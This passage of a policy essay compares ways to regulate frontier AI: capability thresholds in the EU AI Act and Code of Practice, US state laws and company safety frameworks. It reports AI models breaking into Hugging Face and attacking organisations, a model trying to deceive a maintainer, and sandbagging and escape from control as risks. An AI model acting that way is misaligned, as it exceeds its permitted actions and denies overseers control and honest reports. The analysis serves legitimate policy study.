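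In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 case about asbestos, a federal appeals court ruled that manufacturers must test their products and are held to an expert's knowledge of the dangers. An expert on AI agents would know from published research that such agents sometimes break rules when a task goes wrong. A developer with the same duty to test couldn't excuse itself by saying it hadn't tested its own model.

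Ignorance protects a manufacturer even less under the EU directive. A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, but what the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. Member states can remove even this defence for some products. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, the developer must disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court will presume the product was defective.

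Courts would still have to decide how much testing is enough. A developer could satisfy a loosely worded duty with short tests in settings where its model was unlikely to misbehave. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it, according to Bernard and Hendrix, of rushing out models with too little safety testing. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents.

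## Which basis current AI rules use

Courts usually consider whether a developer tested its model properly only after someone has suffered a loss. The European Union and several American states now require developers of the most advanced models to take precautions beforehand. Nearly all of these rules apply to a model because of what it can do or how much computation went into training it. Its tendencies mostly matter later, when the developer assesses the risk, and its conduct matters mainly for deciding which incidents the developer must report.

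### The EU's capability trigger

The EU's AI Act regulates many products according to what the maker intends the system to do. For example, software for screening job applicants counts as high-risk, while similar software for sorting holiday photographs does not. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover.

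General-purpose models have no single intended use, so the Act classifies them mainly by capability. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

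This definition is relative and doesn't mention any particular harm. A model that matched the best in 2024 might be far behind by 2026 and no longer meet the definition, even though it could do as much damage as before.

Under the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, unless its developer shows otherwise. The presumption was added because comparing every new model with the best ones would take a lot of testing. The total includes computation for the main training run, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The threshold is a tenth of the limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, the abandoned American export control on model weights.

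The preamble calls computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". More computation has generally produced more capable models, and developers can estimate it in advance, as with the export rule. Under the procedure in *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. According to the preamble, though, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market.

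According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, the Commission's guidelines let a developer contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities. The developer then has the burden of proof, but only has to show that the model is well behind the best ones, not that it can't do anything dangerous. Benchmark scores are reasonably good evidence of such a gap.

When the Commission designates a model itself, it considers criteria such as the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. These concern capabilities and affordances. None of the criteria concerns what the model tends to do, so a mediocre model that is unusually prone to deceiving people wouldn't qualify on that ground.

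The presumption may already cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code in 2025 assumed that the strictest duties would apply to between five and 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Act's text still had the original figure in late July.

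The Commission can also add benchmarks to the test. Its research service has published a study of how this might work, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). A benchmark would measure capability more directly than computation does, but developers would learn the result later and might dispute how the testers obtained it.

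### What the EU enforces

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

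The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which requires them to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

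The first major dispute began with what models did. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for details. It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

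*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

To show that a developer broke the AI Act after a break-in by its model, the Commission would have to show that the company failed in one of its duties, for example by assessing the risk badly. The Act may not apply at all, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this. Bloomberg's sources thought that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If they are wrong, the Act would regulate a model based on what it could do after release but wouldn't cover what it had already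 done in the laboratory.

### Three lists in the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are general. A voluntary Code of Practice explains one way to meet them, and companies that don't sign it must show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, distinguishes capabilities, propensities and affordances more clearly than most laws do. Its Appendix 1.3 lists examples of each that companies must consider when identifying risks.

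The 14 capabilities include offensive hacking, helping to make chemical or biological weapons, long-term planning, automating AI research, evading human oversight, and knowing when someone is testing the model. The ten propensities include misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, "hallucinating", harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and colluding with other AI systems. They also include "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have.

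The list of affordances has 13 entries. It also covers other features of a model's setting, such as access to tools or critical infrastructure, the number of users, the degree of human oversight, and how easily someone could steal the model or remove its safeguards.

Deception appears in two of the lists because the ability to deceive is a capability, while a tendency to use that ability harmfully is a propensity. Tools are also in two lists, since being able to use a web browser is a capability and having access to one is an affordance. A few entries are harder to place. For example, the Code lists a lack of reliable performance as a propensity, though in many cases it could equally be a limit on what the model can do.

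Companies must then evaluate the model and describe its capabilities, propensities and affordances in a report to the AI Office. They must update the report if any of these changes materially, for example because the model gets new tools. So the Code requires companies to examine tendencies, but it gives capabilities a more important role. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a bad tendency in a weaker model doesn't qualify.

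The Code also requires a company to define tiers of risk by capability when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The company must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and it "may additionally" include propensities. For example, a tier might begin when a model can take over a corporate network without help. The company could add a limit on how often the model attacks targets that no person chose, but the Code doesn't require one.

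This approach is easiest to understand for three of the four risks that every company must assess: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and manipulation of large groups or powerful people. For these three, the Code mainly addresses what the model would enable people to do. The fourth risk is that people lose control of the model, which according to the Code may result from misalignment, deception or power-seeking. A tier based on capability can show that a model would be hard to stop if it resisted, but not how likely it is to resist.

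### When a new model counts as similarly safe

A company can skip some of the Code's requirements, such as using outside evaluators, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Appendix 2.2 sets different standards of evidence for capabilities and propensities.

The company has to benchmark the new model's capabilities. The new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on tests of both general ability and abilities relevant to the risk. The company can disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk. For propensities, there must be "no known differences" that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. The same condition applies to safeguards and, in addition to the benchmarks, to capabilities.

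Suppose a developer retrains a model to work faster. The new version scores slightly lower on hacking tests, but the retraining also makes it more likely to break rules when a task goes wrong. The developer has measured the drop in hacking scores but may not know about the increased tendency to break rules. Since nobody has found a difference in propensity, the new model could count as similarly safe.

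Other parts of the Code make this less likely. The company must consider whether the new model creates any materially different risk scenario, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and take account of any other reasonable grounds for concern. A company that knew its new training method encouraged rule-breaking couldn't honestly ignore that. But the appendix doesn't require a specific test of propensity, so a company that looks less carefully may find it easier to qualify.

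Conversely, if Mythos 5.2's greater skill at finding vulnerabilities materially increased the risk of cyberattacks, the model wouldn't count as similarly safe for that risk, however much its behaviour had improved.

### Eliciting a tendency

The Code also requires companies to elicit propensities, which blurs the difference between propensities and capabilities. Its glossary defines elicitation as systematically enhancing a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" so that testers can measure the full range that someone could probably attain.

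This suits capabilities, but testers may learn very little about a tendency from the full range. With hostile instructions or a little further training, they might get the office assistant to delete files without permission in every job. That would demonstrate a capability, but they still would not know how often the assistant does this in an ordinary office.

Evaluators still have a good reason to search for hidden tendencies, because a model might behave well only because it recognises a test. The Code tells evaluators to minimise the risk of such deception. Unusual prompts or further training might reveal behaviour that a standard test would miss.

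The Code also requires testers to match the conditions in which people are expected to use the model, and to produce results that are a suitable guide to its behaviour outside the test. A test that met these requirements could measure an ordinary tendency. The "and/or" in the definition gives companies further room to choose. A careful company would report both the rate in expected use and the highest rate its testers could produce, because they measure different things. The Code doesn't explicitly require companies to report both.

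### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so the California law doesn't cover some models that the EU presumes to have systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that also had annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

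Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, and probably how many people use its products, but it isn't evidence about the model. Two companies could train identical models, and only the one with higher revenue would have to publish a safety framework. The other would still have to publish some information about its model and report critical safety incidents.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes in one of several ways. One is by giving expert-level help with weapons, such as biological weapons, which depends mainly on the model's capability.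 Others depend on what the model itself would do, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

SB 53's duty to report incidents depends on conduct. The law has four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception doesn't have to hurt anyone, but it must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to bring it out. Without that exception for tests, a developer that tested thoroughly for deception would have to report the tests that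 found it.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow in some respects, and neither the PyPI episode nor the AISI test appears to meet it. Nobody was injured in the PyPI episode, and Mythos 5 didn't deceive Anthropic to escape its monitoring. In the AISI test, the person it tried to deceive was a software maintainer, not its developer.

The EU Code imposes a broader duty to report. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The PyPI episode could well count as a serious breach, if the Act covers testing. According to 高, the European Parliament member Brando Benifei complained after the Hugging Face break-in that the EU had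 learned of it from a company's blog post.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's legislature had first passed a version with a broader definition of an incident, which included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That definition might well have covered the PyPI episode. Lawmakers later brought the Act closer to California's law.

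Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to a July 2026 article by Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. As with the other two laws, whether a developer is covered does not depend on any measure of how its models tend to behave.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

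Companies wrote capability thresholds into their own policies before legislators required them. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework is liable to a penalty of up to $1 million, so the state can enforce a threshold that the company chose.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

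If the danger is that users will misuse the model, OpenAI mainly has to show that they can't get dangerous help from it. If the danger is that the model will act harmfully by itself, OpenAI can argue either that the model lacks the ability to do so, or that it reliably follows human values or instructions and has shown few signs of deception. The second argument depends on propensity, and becomes important once OpenAI can no longer rely on the first.

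The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. It also covers misalignment, but the trigger is still an ability. A model meets it when it is good enough at reasoning about its situation and acting stealthily that, without further precautions, the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The framework doesn't require evidence that the model wants to do this or often tries.

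Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also starts from dangerous abilities, including help with weapons and the automation of AI research. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It publishes risk reports that consider both what its models could do and what they are likely to do. The company might once have argued in a report that a model was too weak to carry out sabotage. As models improve, it has to rely more on evidence about their tendencies, and on monitoring and limited access in case that evidence is wrong.

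One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much AI speeds up AI progress, and either an observed or an expected speedup can meet it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

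A trigger based on expected progress relies on a forecast of capability, so, like the EU's computation threshold, it can apply before a dangerous model exists. But anyone with the records can check how much computation a developer used, while a forecast depends on the company's judgement. A company that wanted to delay its obligations could forecast slower progress, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong without internal data.

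### Dario Amodei's legislative proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed five elements for American legislation on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the development of the most advanced models. The plan would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

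The waiting period would have a capability trigger, because it would depend on how much stronger the new model was, regardless of how well it behaved. Other parts would regulate the company's conduct. For instance, evaluators inside a company can see whether its staff follow their own safety procedures, which tests of the finished model can't show.

Evidence about a model's tendencies would still matter for deciding what to do next. Amodei argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers hold a model back "when something looks wrong". Something might look wrong because of how the model behaved in a test, even if its abilities were no greater than expected. A government deciding whether to block a training run could use the same evidence.

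*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in effect accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that would serve its own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had responded to Amodei's first essay in September by asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

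These critics object mainly to who would write the rules and who would benefit, not to using capability as the trigger. But the choice of trigger affects how strong their objection is. A rule for the most capable models would restrict Anthropic early, since it makes some of them. The same rule could later burden a smaller competitor more, if its models were as capable but it had less money for auditors and evaluators. Adding a revenue threshold, as the states have done, would protect that competitor but leave some equally capable models with fewer checks.

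None of the rules in the table determines who compensates a victim, which still depends mainly on product liability and negligence law. The last column therefore covers reporting duties and penalties.

| Rule | Trigger | Main requirement | Reporting duty or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and keep the model secure | Report serious incidents; fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
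| EU Code of Practice | Same models, if the developer signs | Assess capabilities, propensities and affordances; define risk tiers by capability | Report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework with capability thresholds | Report critical incidents within 15 days; up to $1 million per violation |
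| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework | Report critical incidents within 72 hours; up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Similar to the other state laws |
| Company frameworks | A dangerous capability that the company has observed, expects or can't rule out | Add safeguards; show that the remaining risk is acceptable, partly from evidence of tendency | Penalties under SB 53 for breaking a published framework |
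| Amodei's proposal | Mainly capability, such as a much stronger model | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and a waiting period | Government could block risky training |

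## The case for regulating by capability, and what it misses

Most current AI rules start from what a model can do, or from a rough proxy for it. The argument for this approach has four premises. First, a system can't cause or assist a harm that is beyond its abilities. Second, an ability persists even when users, people who steal the model, or later training change how the system tends to behave. Third, testers can measure ability before release. Fourth, some harms are so large that regulators should act before they happen.

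Kevin Frazier, a fellow at Texas Law, defends a version of this argument in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He wants regulators to focus on "threshold-crossing capabilities", which let people do harm that was impossible or impractical before. His examples include designing deadlier pathogens and finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure without human guidance. He would leave "boring AI", such as tutoring and scheduling software, to existing law, partly because broad AI rules cost small companies the most.

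### Harm that takes little ability

Almost by definition, a system can't do what it lacks the ability to do. Developers rely on this when they argue that a model is safe because it failed a test of some dangerous ability, though the argument also depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit it. The premise is of limited use because many harms require very little ability.

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, cites an investigation that found most models often answered questions about elections incorrectly. If a popular chatbot answered two million questions about when and where to vote and got 3% of them wrong, it could misinform 60,000 people. A threshold for dangerous abilities would not cover this chatbot, because the harm comes from its reach and from users' misplaced trust in it. A more capable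 model would probably do less of this harm.

Even a model's accurate answers can be used to mislead people. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. Someone spreading such information needs only a model that can summarise news stories correctly, and can add the misleading context separately.

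Frazier would answer that existing law can deal with familiar harms like these after modest changes. That is reasonable for deceptive advertising or discrimination, which courts have handled for decades. He finds privacy harder to classify. Software can infer a pregnancy from purchases even though the customer never agreed to reveal it, and laws based on consent don't deal with this well. Frazier considers it a new kind of threat but accepts that others may disagree. This software needn't be very advanced, so a rule for the most capable models could miss some new threats as well as familiar ones.

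### Cutting the hacking out of Kimi

The main argument for basing rules on capability rather than tendency is that a system's abilities persist even when its tendencies change. Refusal training, for example, is easy to undo. Barnett and Thiergart write that, according to experts, determined governments could steal the weights of the most advanced models, or may already have done so. A thief would get the model's abilities and could run it without the filters.

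A developer can also try to remove the ability itself. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this before it published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in November 2026. The company had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

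Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code it chose. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

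The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but they removed only about a sixth of the lead the new model would otherwise have had over its predecessor (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Most of the improvement probably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap between the two versions' scores. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, the model would score about 54% on a single attempt without the cuts and 43% with them.

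Anyone who downloads the model can try to restore the abilities Moonshot removed by training it on security material, which is easy to find. The comparison doesn't show how much that would cost. If it cost $1,000, removing the abilities would protect people little better than refusal training does, but at $10 million, most criminals couldn't afford to restore them. A regulator who wanted to reward developers for removing abilities would therefore need a second score, measured after skilled testers had spent a fixed budget trying to restore them.

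There is some evidence that hacking ability can lag well behind general ability. In July, Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it mostly on answers from Claude, and that these contained little offensive hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable in this way. Even if this explanation is right, the lag was short, because K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, was much better at hacking by October, despite the cuts.

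### How early a test can warn

Governments can get useful measurements of a model's abilities before its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the UK institute and its American counterpart, and was published before Moonshot released K3's weights. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks. K3 failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

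TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, so their estimate of its overall ability was less certain. But they found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

Testing a model before release may still be too late if the model itself could do harm, because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a powerful model could escape its developer's control during training or internal use. Developers therefore look for "precursor" abilities, weaker ones that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a developer might add precautions once a model can exploit known flaws, expecting the ability to discover new ones to come later. This works only if the gap between the two is wide enough and the developer tests often enough. One improvement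 in training might also produce both abilities at once.

Progress was abrupt on CyScenarioBench, a test from the company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on it at the end of 2025. Within a few months the best closed models had begun to solve some of the tasks, and K3 later did too. A regulator can't tell from scores of zero whether models are a month or five years away from succeeding, so early warning also requires easier tests.

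A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training can sometimes reveal what the model can do, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt this would work for a new type of attack, because nobody would have examples to train the model on.

Developers may also be better off not testing their models for dangerous abilities, as under some liability rules. A company that finds its model useful to criminals may have to disclose that, so Narayanan and Kapoor want independent testers to lead the testing. A law could also fine a developer that skipped the required precautions if someone later showed that its model had the dangerous ability all along.

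These problems mostly affect failed tests, since one success is enough to prove that a model has an ability. A rule that applies once someone has demonstrated an ability therefore has stronger evidence behind it than a rule that exempts models because no one has demonstrated it.

### Harms too large to wait for

Liability law applies after an injury, and no AI company could compensate the families if a new pathogen killed ten million people. Frazier argues that biological weapons once required an advanced state programme, and that AI may put them within reach of people with little scientific training. Officials can monitor a state's access to dangerous materials to some extent, but they can't monitor everyone. He wants controls in place "before malicious actors can exploit these novel capabilities".

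A large potential harm justifies a rule only if the model makes that harm more likely. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. A model that raises that chance by a tenth adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, while one that only repeats what is in a textbook may add almost none. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. They argued in 2024 that information on creating pathogens was already online, and that the hard parts were getting the materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it.

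Marginal risk has to be measured again as models improve. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor also reported that open models' ability to automate the search for vulnerabilities added little cybersecurity risk. That judgement is hard to defend now that anyone can download a model that exploits 81% of the flaws in Moonshot's test.

The possibility of catastrophe is a reason to act early, but it doesn't by itself show that capability is the right thing to measure. Regulators could also act early by requiring every developer to secure its computers. The case for regulating by capability depends on the other premises, and it is much stronger for pathogens than for fraud, where victims can often recover their money.

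### The same skill for defence and attack

The overbreadth objection is that a rule based on capability covers good uses along with bad ones. For example, a hospital's security team and a criminal gang may search the same software for the same flaw, and their work differs mainly in what they do after finding it. A ban on models that can find such flaws would also take a defensive tool away from the hospital.

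Developers have found these uses hard to separate in training. The Chinese company Z.ai rewarded its GLM-5.3 model for finding security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model also became much better at building attacks that exploit them, and Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the risk. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by helping more organisations check their own software, including old, neglected systems (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

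A rule can be narrower than a ban on everything useful to hackers. According to AsiaOne, export controls that China proposed in October would ban AI technology for generating malware but only restrict tools that help people find vulnerabilities. This distinction is sensible for specialised products, since malware generators have fewer lawful uses, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that can both generate malware and find vulnerabilities.

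Even when attackers and defenders have the same model, they may not benefit equally. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. The attacker only has to read the fix, while the defender has to get it onto millions of computers. Defenders have the advantage before a program's release, when they can search the code and outsiders can't. Who benefits more from a new ability therefore depends partly on who gets it first, and a rule based only on the model can't control that.

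### One model, two products

Anthropic controls access in this way with a single model. In June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a Fable 5 user asked about certain sensitive topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the redirected requests were harmless. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

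The versions that followed in November have the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

A capability test of the bare model would give Fable and Mythos the same score. If a law banned models with that score, the public would lose Fable and vetted defenders would lose Mythos. If the law allowed them, Anthropic could sell Mythos to anyone. Neither rule accounts for the safeguards or the vetting, which are the only differences between the two products.

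Someone who stole the weights would still get the same abilities whichever product they came from, so the duty to protect the weights should depend on what the model can do without safeguards. Duties to vet customers and block requests should depend on the product, because its safeguards and customers determine who can use those abilities. A regulator would need to test Fable with its safeguards on as well as off, because if a beginner can get round its filters, there is little reason to treat it differently from Mythos.

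### Is safety a property of a model?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The harmful part is in the file, which the model never receives. The only way to stop a model from writing such emails is to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, such as scanners that check incoming mail and lists of dangerous web addresses.

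McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Safety researchers working on the most advanced AI models, by contrast, typically consider dangers that don't depend on any particular use, such as whether a model can evade human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some precautions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

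Phishing is also an unusually favourable example for their argument, because most people can write a convincing email and a scanner can delete it. Very few people can design a dangerous virus, and there is no equally easy way to stop one from spreading. When an ability is rare and the outside defences are weak, a model that has it greatly increases the harm people can do.

The argument also mainly concerns whether a model can tell good requests from bad ones, so it weakens rules that rely on refusals more than rules based on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend testing what attackers could do with the latest models, to give early warning to the people who build defences. They also point out that a company hosting a model can review hundreds of requests from one account and spot a pattern that no single request reveals. Nobody can do this when a criminal runs an open-weight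 model on their own computer.

### When most new models pass

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, using an index that combines several tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published its weights. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

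Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

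A law restricting every model that could solve half the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test would have exempted Kimi K3 in July. By late October, it would have covered both K3.1 Pro and a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. Once nearly every new model exceeds the threshold, it no longer helps officials decide which ones to examine first. Restrictions on a closed model also protect the public for only a few months before people can download something similar. Defenders can still fix many flaws in those months if they use the time.

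Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models to examine, but a hospital's software doesn't become safer when more models can break into it. Moonshot's own standard is also relative to what other models can do. The company says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. On its test, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. If every developer followed this standard, open models could keep getting better at hacking as long as closed models did so first. The standard also overlooks safeguards. The public versions of the best closed models have filters that block many attacks, so an equally capable open model gives criminals hacking ability they couldn't easily get before.

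Regulators would do better to keep the threshold where serious harm becomes possible and change what happens to models that cross it. The first model to cross might need months of testing and restricted access. Once dozens have crossed, another hosted model with good filters adds little risk, and officials could do more good by protecting likely targets of attack. Frazier proposes several such defences, including infrastructure backup systems that are cut off from the internet and faster vaccine development.

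### Examining a model without banning it

Most of these objections are much stronger against a ban than against a rule that uses capability to decide which models officials examine. Suppose 40 models a year pass a threshold, and three of them would cause serious harm if their developers released them as planned. A ban would stop those three along with 37 useful ones. Reviewing all 40 at $2 million each would cost $80 million, and if the reviews caught two of the three, developers could release the other 38. Whether that is better than a ban depends on how much damage the missed model would do, but for most capabilities the lost benefits of 37 useful models would be far greater than the cost of the reviews.

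A review can also consider what the capability score leaves out. Officials could approve Fable for the public and Mythos only for vetted organisations, and they could ask what defences exist outside the model. Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical of relying on tests to prove safety, but they think the results can give governments and companies a shared basis for deciding when to add oversight or restrict development.

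A ban may still be right for a few abilities. If a specialised model could do almost nothing except design deadlier viruses, the public would lose very little if it were banned. Publishing a model's weights also needs stricter rules than hosting the model, because a company can add filters to a hosted model after discovering an unexpected danger but can't recall files that people have already downloaded. The review would have to finish before publication, and the reviewers would need the power to block it.

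## The case for regulating by tendency or conduct, and what it misses

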